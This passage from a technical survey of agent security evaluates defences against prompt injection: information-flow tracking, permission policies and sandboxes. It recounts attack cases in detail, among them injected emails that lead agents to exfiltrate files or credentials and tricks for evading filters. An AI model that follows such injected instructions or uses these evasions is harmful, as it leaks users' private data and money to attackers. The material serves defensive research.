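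Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and skipped any call that failed the policy, without asking the user. No attack that violated the policy succeeded, although one workspace case contained a possible injection in text labelled as trusted. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. With attacks, the losses were under 1% and 3%, respectively. On the Slack suite, the agent completed only 22% of tasks with the judge and 33% with the attention screener, because many of these tasks require acting on what a web page says. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without a user's confirmation.

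They measured false refusals separately, in 37 hand-written tasks involving private data. Converted from percentages, the results are:

| Method | Asked the user unnecessarily | Hid private data when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Remove all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| RTBAS with a judge | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

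The judge identified exactly the right categories of private data for 70% of calls. The attention screener did so for 57%, no better than assuming that every call used all the private data. Its AgentDojo results may also be inflated, since its training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases. Both versions roughly doubled the time and price of a banking task.

### Recording the source of each argument

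*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which checks each argument of a tool call separately, as in the payment example. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. An email's recipient is a target and its body is content. PACT records where every value came from and gives it one of four trust levels, from highest to lowest: trusted constant, user, tool output and external source. A value built from several others keeps all their origins and takes the lowest of their trust levels.

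Before a call, the monitor checks that each argument *v* satisfies

trust(*v*) ≥ the minimum for its role, and origins(*v*) ∩ forbidden origins = ∅.

One failure blocks the call, unless a trusted procedure approves that value for that role. For instance, a company could write a procedure to confirm that an account belongs to an approved supplier. An agent could then pay some bills whose account numbers came from an email.

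If the roles and origins are correct, the check is deterministic. Fan and colleagues first supplied them by hand for nine harmless scenarios and eight attacks. PACT decided all 17 correctly, as expected with correct inputs.

A deployed system has to find that information itself. PACT assigns roles from the tool's description. It assigns origins by exact matching where possible, then by rules of thumb, and finally by asking a language model. On 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right. Fan and colleagues say that uncertain cases fall back to the stricter label and that their formal guarantee doesn't assume the inference is accurate. The rules they describe for assigning roles mention accounts and recipients but not amounts, so in the payment example, a developer might have to add the requirement on the amount.

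They then tested the automatic version on AgentDojo against their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL. The table shows the share of the 97 user tasks that each agent completed.

| Model | No defence | Their FIDES | Their CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 55.7% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 48.5% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 59.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
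| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 19.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

PACT stopped every attack on the first three models. For the last two, the paper gives both 96.3% and 100%. These results are weak evidence of security, because the percentages correspond to 27 attacks rather than AgentDojo's usual 629 cases, and the undefended agents already withstood 24 to 26 of the 27. On Qwen-max, PACT stopped the only attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

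The comparison with FIDES and CaMeL is also doubtful. Fan and colleagues say both systems make one decision about a whole call, but CaMeL's policies receive separate tags for each argument, and FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. On all five models, Fan and colleagues' version of FIDES let through at least as many attacks as got through with no defence, whereas no attack succeeded in Costa and colleagues' own tests of FIDES.

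The tests of PACT's parts are more useful. On AgentDojo, utility was 14.4% when every argument had to come from the user or a trusted constant, and 18.6% when the requirement depended on the argument's role. In a controlled test, discarding a value's origins between steps reduced the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could pass through one tool and look like that tool's own output. In a seven-day trial with 280 calls, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and refused none of the 267 harmless calls.

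*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that freezes the arguments of each proposed call and looks for each one in a record of earlier values. A match links the argument to its source. The system then finds the smallest intervention that cuts every recorded path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, which often means blocking the call. A separate check compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's request.

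Li and colleagues make clear that they proved their guarantee for one version and tested another. The version with the guarantee keeps the cut and rechecks the final call. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approved it, and it can repair calls without rechecking them.

Across eight benchmarks and three model families, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced utility by at most three percentage points. But when Li and colleagues removed components one at a time, in 1,167 paired cases, most of the security gain came from the authority check, so the results are weaker evidence for tracing arguments than they first appear. An adaptive search failed on all 30 of its targets, which is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

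### Influence that leaves no matching text

Matching text is deterministic, but a model can act on an injection without copying it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page tells an agent to put a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten "in polished analyst language". The private information reaches the memo, but a search for the note's original sentences won't find it.

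How easily an attacker can evade a matching rule depends on which text the rule checks. Suppose a rule blocks a payment if the account number appears in an untrusted page. An attacker can put the number in the page in two halves and ask the model to join them. This fails if the rule instead allows only account numbers that appear in the user's request, because the joined number isn't there. The second rule is a safer check on who gets paid, but it also refuses legitimate numbers that the agent had to look up.

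A match still doesn't show that the user wanted the value used that way. If the user writes that the landlord has moved from account 8820 to account 4471, an injection could cause the model to pay the old account. Both numbers came from the user, so the check would pass.

Stopping secrets from leaving is harder, because the software has to recognise private information in whatever form the model writes it. PACE searches for protected values in their original form and in a fixed set of encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss values that are paraphrased, translated or split.

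Cai and colleagues try to find such influence with NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run:

1. It records how data from each untrusted source passed through tools and stored memory, including between sessions.
2. For each sensitive call, it looks for the source in the arguments, using a marker it added earlier, overlapping text and similarity of meaning.
3. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained only a neutral placeholder.
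4. It reports any apparent influence, with the path from source to call and a confidence score.

The recorded path and the exact marker search are deterministic. Similarity of meaning is an estimate, and the third step relies on a model's prediction. Cai and colleagues say that the model's confidence score shouldn't be treated as a calibrated probability. NeuroTaint doesn't block calls, so it has no attack success rate or utility loss of its own.

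NeuroTaint's developers tested it on 400 scenarios they had written for 20 agent frameworks, using GPT-4.1 mini. It found 187 of the 200 cases of influence and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. Ten of the 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing, delayed use of memory or similar weakening of the original text. The FIDES baseline found 108 cases and raised 106 false alarms. But that baseline relied on known paths between tools and raised no alarms on four frameworks, so it is a poor stand-in for labels that cover everything the model has read. On the existing InjecAgent and ToolEmu benchmarks, NeuroTaint and the baseline did about equally well.

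With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agents, NeuroTaint flagged only 54.7% of the scenarios designed to include influence. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model stopping some attacks before they reached a sensitive call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the NeuroTaint and FIDES papers hadn't been peer reviewed and advises more caution about conclusions in this area.

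Which input influenced a tool call remains uncertain even when we can look inside the model. In one example from *GIF* (2026), attention scores attribute 9% of the influence to an address that the output never used, while GIF's own measure, based on the model's gradients, gives zero. GIF's proof covers only small changes to the input the model received, and computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. *Sightline* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where a passage receives little attention but still decides the output. It concludes that any method that drops labels while leaving the text in place must also state how often it misses an influence.

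Private data can influence an agent's action even when none of that data appears in the action's text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shares a page of true and false records about someone and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent deletes the false records but refuses to delete the true ones, so the attacker learns which are true. The request looks like ordinary editing and contains no prompt injection.

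Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, uses ordinary code to intercept every call that writes or shares data, track labels and check the destination. To check whether an output reveals a protected record, it gives a separate model the records and the proposed output. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is still a model's judgment, but they say that the attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the comparison and that the separate model isn't given the attacker's conversation. However, the output it inspects could contain text that the attacker wrote.

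FlowSeal limited leaks to 0–3.3% of protected items across the tests and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a live test with Gmail and Notion, it cut the page-cleaning attack's leak rate from 34.7% to zero. These tests exclude prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues justify by citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails six times less often than an earlier model. However, some of Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

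### What a wrong estimate can cause

All these systems combine estimates with deterministic rules, but their mistakes have different consequences:

| System | Main estimate | Deterministic part | Result of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive analysis | Whether fewer inputs give a similar answer | The label on those inputs | A worse answer or a stricter label |
| RTBAS | Which regions matter | Removing text and checking labels | Missing information or an extra question |
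| PACT | Roles, and origins without an exact match | Checking each argument | A false refusal or a successful attack |
| PACE | Whether a match captures where a value came from | Checking recorded paths and authority | A missed path, though the authority check still applies |
| NeuroTaint | Similarity and the effect of removing a source | Recording paths and matching markers | A false alarm or a missed influence |
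| FlowSeal | Whether an output reveals a record | Intercepting calls and checking destinations | A false refusal or a leak |

An attacker can also target the influence estimate itself. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) points out that a model used to analyse untrusted content has to read that content, so an injection may fool it too. The paper's system, SARA, therefore doesn't treat influence as proof of an attack. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result has to influence the call by supplying the file's identifier, but it must not be able to add a second recipient. SARA records the actions suggested in tool results, then checks whether the user's request and earlier authorised steps support the call and its arguments.

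In SARA's four main test settings on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time. But SARA also uses a model to interpret text, and its designers count any unauthorised call that a misjudgment lets through as a failure of the defence. For a bank transfer, an operator could avoid relying on that judgment by requiring the account number to appear in the user's request or on an approved list, and asking the user about everything else.

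## Permission rules for tool calls, and who writes them

A permission rule can let an agent send money only to accounts on an approved list. The rule doesn't need labels showing where the account number came from, because it checks only the tool, its arguments and the user the agent is working for. Such rules are easier to add to an existing agent than taint tracking, and cloud providers already offer similar ones to control what people and programs may do. But deciding what the rules should be is hard when nobody can predict the agent's next task.

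### How the check decides

Permission rules apply the old principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent whose flight search returns an instruction to authorise a $500 payment. An agent allowed to search for flights but not to pay couldn't carry out that instruction. The paper also calls for complete mediation, which means checking every attempt, not only the first. Narisetty and colleagues list fail-safe defaults as another principle, under which the software refuses anything that no rule permits.

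A check built on these principles runs in a fixed order:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the software holds it.
2. Code finds the rules for that tool and tests their conditions against the arguments and the user.
3. If a "refuse" rule matches, the code blocks the call, whatever the other rules say.
4. Otherwise, if an "ask" rule matches, a person decides.
5. Otherwise, if an "allow" rule matches, the call runs.
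6. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call.

A small policy for an agent that pays invoices might look like this:

```
refuse  pay_invoice   if amount > 5000
ask     pay_invoice   if user in finance_team
                      and account in supplier_accounts
                      and amount > 500
allow   pay_invoice   if user in finance_team
                      and account in supplier_accounts
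allow   read_invoice  if user in finance_team
```

For a user in the finance team, it gives these results:

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay £320 to a supplier's account | Allowed |
| Pay £2,400 to a supplier's account | A person decides |
| Pay £9,000 to a supplier's account | Refused, over the limit |
| Pay £50 to an unknown account | Refused, no rule matches |
| Delete an invoice | Refused, no rule matches |

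The policy refuses the last two calls by default, so nobody had to foresee them. It checks the account rather than the supplier's name because a forged invoice could combine a real name with the attacker's account.

Some harmful payments still pass. An injection could make the agent pay a real supplier £400 that the company doesn't owe, and a dishonest supplier could send a false invoice. The call doesn't contain the information needed to catch either. The agent could also pay £2,400 as six payments of £400 and never trigger the question. The check needs a record of earlier payments to prevent that.

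### Coarser rules

The simplest permission rules control only which tools the agent has, not the arguments it passes to them. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter on AgentDojo. Before the agent reads any data, a model chooses the tools that the user's request needs, and the software removes the rest. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker also wants a payment.

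It also works badly when the agent learns what it needs only partway through a task. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports tests of the filter on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where later steps depend more heavily on what earlier ones return:

| Model and benchmark | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
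| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% | 66.7% | 15.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% | 44.2% | 16.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% | 39.5% | 33.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% | 24.4% | 30.9% | 1.1% |

The number of tasks Gemini completed fell by more than half even on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o-mini's fell only a little, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model as well as on the kind of task.

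Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers attacks that change something without stealing data.

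Two properties can still be enough for an attack, for example when a stranger's issue leads the triage agent to overwrite a build script. The rule covers this case only if the developer classifies the repository as a sensitive system, which gives the agent all three properties. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and it suits that role because a developer can apply it in minutes before writing a detailed policy.

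### Rules that need more than the call

Cedar is a language for authorisation rules, and its policies apply to each request separately. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues explain in *Tether* (2026) that such stateless rules can't follow data through several steps. Dogwood, which Amazon Web Services introduced in August 2026, extends Cedar with rules about the history of tool calls. A company could use it to limit how many payments an agent makes to one supplier in a day, which would catch the six payments of £400. Sistla and colleagues object that Dogwood keeps no labels on files. If an agent copies a secret file several times and uploads the last copy, the policy can trace the copies only over a fixed number of steps.

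Other rules, such as Microsoft's policy for Teams messages described earlier, need facts from outside the agent. Microsoft wrote that policy in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. A call to post a message specifies only a channel, so the policy has to look up the channel's members. A fixed list of approved channels would go out of date whenever someone joined. The membership data has to come from Teams, not from the agent, and the check can't account for people who join after the message is posted and read the channel's history.

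Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language for database queries, in a system called FORGE. One of their rules is:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so FORGE refuses a protected call that has no approval. A refusal overrides any permission. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default chosen by the operator, which may be to allow the call. FORGE also records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced a call. Its rules can refer to that record, so FORGE can enforce information-flow policies as well as simple permissions.

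Palumbo and colleagues started with an agent that repeated the user's request to the model as a defence. On AgentDojo, adding a policy based on that record cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. This is a large loss, but a stricter information-flow policy reduced the share further, to 33.2%.

In another test, the rules helped the agent complete more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into Datalog. One rule blocks any booking that includes bags the customer didn't ask for. Averaged over three models, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. FORGE returns the reason for each refusal, so the agent can correct ordinary mistakes.

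FORGE's guarantee assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the recorded facts are accurate, and that the policy matches its owner's intent. If a policy permits a harmful call, FORGE will run it.

### Policies written by hand

People can read a hand-written policy, and software can check it for contradictions before anyone uses it, but writing a good one takes a long time. Sistla and colleagues recall that security engineers took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policies error-prone even with tools that check types and find overlapping conditions. A general assistant also does too many kinds of work for one fixed policy. For example, sending an email is normal if the user asked for a reply but suspicious if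 they asked for a summary.

A model can help draft the rules before the agent is deployed. FORGE can use one to translate rules from plain English into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a condition or invent one, so they check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements.

Sistla and colleagues used a model to draft their policy iteratively. The model proposed rules, the researchers ran them on recorded tasks to find which rules needed improvement, and a proof checker confirmed that the policy still met their stated safety goals, such as preventing an agent from using the network after reading a sensitive file. The proof covers only those stated goals. Still, drafting a policy this way is fairly safe from injection, provided the model works from the operator's own requirements and people review the result before any attacker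 can exploit it.

### A new policy for each task

Reviewing rules in advance isn't enough for a general assistant, which needs different permissions for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each user request. The model reads the request, the tools' documentation, and information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name and the list of email addresses. It never reads the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then enforces the policy for the whole task.

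In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The model writes a policy that forbids `delete_email` and allows `send_email` if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address, and the subject contains "urgent". Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this on 20 email and file tasks, with an agent running Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The averages are over five trials:

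| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was forwarding security emails to an employee who had asked for them in a message. Conseca blocked this in every task but one, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single injected message and tasks the researchers made up.

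As the exception shows, the design's main limit is that the model has to guess which actions to permit when the user asks for the instructions in an email it can't read to be followed. If it permits many actions, an attacker can use them too. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user or cleaning up tool results so that the model can safely read more of them. They also acknowledge that Conseca judges one action at a time, so it could allow every email in a flood of a thousand.

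The choice of which information to trust can also give attackers an opening. The test version treats file names as trusted, so an attacker who gets the user to save an attachment may be able to use its name to pass a few words to the model that writes the policy.

A rule can also be wrong even when its stated reason is right. The example policy checks the sender by searching for `alice` anywhere in the name, so `malice` would pass. A similar search for `@work.com` would accept `eve@work.com.evil.example` unless the pattern required the address to end there. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing these search patterns with a simpler language that has tests such as "starts with" and "ends with", which would make such mistakes easier for a reviewer to notice.

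### Changing the policy during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The code tests "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that matches no rule. After a refusal, it sends the agent an explanation by default, so the agent can try something else.

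Their main example begins with a user asking the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes to allow the tools for reading emails and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, `alice`, and the model restricts Slack messages to that name.
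4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model may be fooled into proposing to allow `send_email`.

Progent treats the proposals differently according to whether they add permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the new policy P′ allows, a change takes effect automatically only if

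A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, tests this for every tool and every possible set of arguments. Step 3 passes. Steps 2 and 4 fail, because they add permissions, so they need approval. Swapping one permission for another also needs approval, even if the total number stays the same.

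*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that adversarial tool results may cause the updates to loosen the policy. The solver requires approval for any such expansion, but it can't determine whether the expansion is legitimate, so it can't distinguish step 2 from step 4. Whoever approves the changes has to do that.

Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, they also compared different ways of handling updates:

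| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The main results come from the setting with automatic approval, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee has no effect there, because every expansion is approved. The low attack success rates therefore depend on GPT-4o writing narrow policies and usually not adding the attacker's tools, so they partly measure how well the model resists injection. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of the automatic settings.

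For the 0% result, Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add a malicious address. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that promote one legitimate hotel over another, because no permission rule could stop them.

Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules, based on knowledge of which tools to trust, reduced the attack success rate on that benchmark to 0%.

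Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that updates the policy, for example with injected instructions to allow all tools. Even with automatic approval, attack success rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues have since tested Progent independently.

Progent can run as a proxy, a program between an existing agent and its outside services. The user changes the addresses of the model and the tool server in the agent's settings, without changing its code. Calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy, so this setup doesn't meet the requirement that every action be checked. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code instead, which takes a few lines.

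### Suggesting an action and permitting it

In SARA, the system from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026), tool results can suggest any action but cannot authorise one. A model first turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the kinds of action the user has permitted and the people or objects those actions may affect. A second model, called the probe, reads each tool result without seeing the user's request and records any action requested in the text. When SARA reviews a call, it checks whether the call fits the contract, whether it follows from earlier authorised steps, and whether each argument has a legitimate source.

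An attacker might try to make a suggested value look legitimate by having it appear again. Suppose an injected email includes an instruction to send a report to the attacker's address, and the same address later turns up in a contacts search. SARA tracks where the address first appeared, which was in a suggested action, so it doesn't treat the second appearance as evidence that the address is legitimate. Removing this tracking raised attack success on AgentDojo from 0.06% to 0.65% with GPT-4o-mini. Removing the probe's records raised it to 3.37%, and ignoring the check on arguments raised it to 2.49%.

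SARA applies its full review to calls only after the probe has found a suggested action. An attacker could therefore try to avoid the review by phrasing an injection as a fact, such as "Our account number is now 8820", which the probe might not record. The tests provide little evidence about this approach because all four attack wordings presented the malicious task as an instruction or as guidance. Reviewing every consequential action against the contract would close the gap but add model calls to a system that already uses about twice as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

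### Fixed limits around generated rules

A company can write the few rules it cares about most and let a model write the rest. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written ones or a person's approval for risky actions such as unlocking a door. Zhang and colleagues' proposed system adjusts its data-sharing policy automatically but keeps a fixed firewall in case the adjustments go wrong.

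Progent also supports fixed rules. It checks them before the generated policy, and if a fixed rule allows or forbids a call, that decision is final. Suppose the company's fixed rules allow any payment of up to £500 to a supplier, and the user asks the agent to pay one invoice. The generated policy can't restrict the agent to that supplier, because the fixed rule has already allowed payments to the others. The company should instead use fixed rules to forbid payments to unknown accounts or above its limit, and let the generated policy allow the one payment the task needs. If an injection then causes the model to loosen the generated policy and someone approves the change, the agent may pay the wrong supplier, but it still can't pay the attacker's account.

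## Controlling the channels by which data leaves

Data can leave an agent's environment without any tool call that looks like sending. If the agent may run shell commands, one permitted command can start a script that contacts any server on the internet. If the agent's answers appear in a chat window, the window may load an image whose address contains the user's data, with no tool call. Egress controls therefore operate at the points this traffic must pass through, such as the operating system, a network proxy, or the program that displays the answer.

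Unlike the permitted-flow rule, most of these controls don't need labels, because they check only the destination.

### The ways out

| Channel | How data gets out | Main control | Where the control sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network requests | A command or script sends data to a server | No network by default, or an allowlist of sites | The operating system and a proxy |
| Links and images | The address contains the data, and the client loads it automatically | Loading only approved addresses | The chat client or browser |
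| Messages and comments | The agent writes data where an outsider can read it | Holding each message until code has checked it | A separate program that has the right to post |
| Package installs | The installed package runs its own code, which can send data | Installing packages first, then disconnecting | The set-up of the agent's environment |
| Uploads to permitted services | The agent uploads data to an attacker's account on an approved site | Tying each request to the user's own session | A proxy that inspects requests |

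Even looking up a website's address can leak data. A computer does this through the domain name system (DNS) before connecting to the site. A script can put data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs that domain can read the data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers.

### Sandboxes and proxies

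In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a program can open and which connections it can make. An agent that runs code needs a sandbox even if ordinary code checks all its tool calls. The check covers the command that the agent proposes, but NVIDIA points out that if the command starts another program, the check has no control over what that program does. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. The sandbox's limits apply to every program that starts inside it.

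Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy checks each requested domain against an allowlist and prompts the user about new domains. It runs outside the sandbox, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to tamper with.

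The agent's settings files need protection too. They can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically on certain events, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA advises blocking the agent from changing these files, even inside its own workspace and even with the user's approval. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related weakness in Claude Code, which processed material from a project before asking the user whether to trust its folder. In the most direct case, a hook in a downloaded project ran before the question appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

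Proxies can also have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two in Claude Code's proxy, both since fixed. One made the proxy allow all outgoing traffic when it was set to block all of it.

Some proxies also search outgoing requests for secrets, but this is less reliable than blocking the destination. Lan, Kaul and colleagues found in *Silent Egress* (2026) that an attacker can get past simple leak filters by splitting the data over several requests.

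### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of how it contains its agents. It contains them differently in each of three products, depending on what the agent needs to access and whether the typical user can evaluate a shell command.

The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container built with gVisor, software that separates a program from the host's operating system. Files in the container last for one session. The agent can't reach anything on the user's computer, which protects the computer if the agent is hijacked but makes this arrangement unsuitable for work on the user's own files.

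Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, both of which rely on operating system features. Commands can read files, write only inside the workspace, and have no network access by default. The developer can approve exceptions. A process outside the sandbox decides whether the limits apply to each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can still let a command run without those limits.

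Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not know what a shell command does, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork uses a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and files. On the user's disk, it can reach only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. The user can make the selected folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. Shortcuts need careful handling, because one inside an approved folder may point to a file outside it.

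At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine's limits don't cover those servers. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators choose which ones to allow.

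Isolation also makes attacks harder for defenders to detect. Companies run software that looks for signs of an attack on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### The pasted prompt

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, described earlier, a pasted prompt led Claude to send an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The theft required Claude both to read a credentials file in the employee's home directory and to send its contents to a server the employee had never used.

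Limits on file access would have blocked the first step, and limits on network access would have blocked the second, regardless of who requested those steps. The model's own defences had nothing to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

In Claude Code, the limit on network access is more dependable than the limit on file access. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can read files by default, so a developer who wants to keep credentials out of reach has to restrict reading as well.

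After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack for discussion. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the researchers added a unique marker to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked it up.

### An approved domain that led to the attacker

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`. That address also accepts file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account.

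In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that exploited this. The user gave the agent a document containing hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload one of the user's confidential files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

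The security company PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in another test. PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in claude.ai, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Approving a domain lets the agent use every function reachable there, including ones the operator didn't intend. For example, an operator might approve a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries. If the site also lets people publish files, an injection can give the agent a key to the attacker's account, and the agent can publish the operator's files to that account.

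Anthropic fixed the leak with another proxy, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request made with the attacker's key. It also blocks a feature that could make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address on the agent's behalf.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the request's origin is clear only there. To Anthropic's servers, an upload with the attacker's key looks like ordinary use by another customer. But a proxy in the same machine as the agent's code is easier to attack than one outside. Anthropic says only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained full control of the operating system inside it, and the new proxy is presumably not one of those two.

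The virtual machine itself was never breached. Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of components they build themselves, because mature isolation software has withstood far more attacks than a new proxy has.

### Keeping credentials outside

An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, but it can still use the password if a program outside the sandbox adds it to approved requests.

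Anthropic does this for the web version of Claude Code, which needs access to the user's code on GitHub:

1. The agent's sandbox contains a limited credential made for Anthropic's proxy.
2. The agent sends its change to the proxy with that credential.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the change goes to the branch that the user configured.
4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards it.

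A hijacked agent could still put bad code on the permitted branch, but it couldn't steal the token and use it elsewhere. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

Many agents still lack these protections. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it usually found the same four problems:

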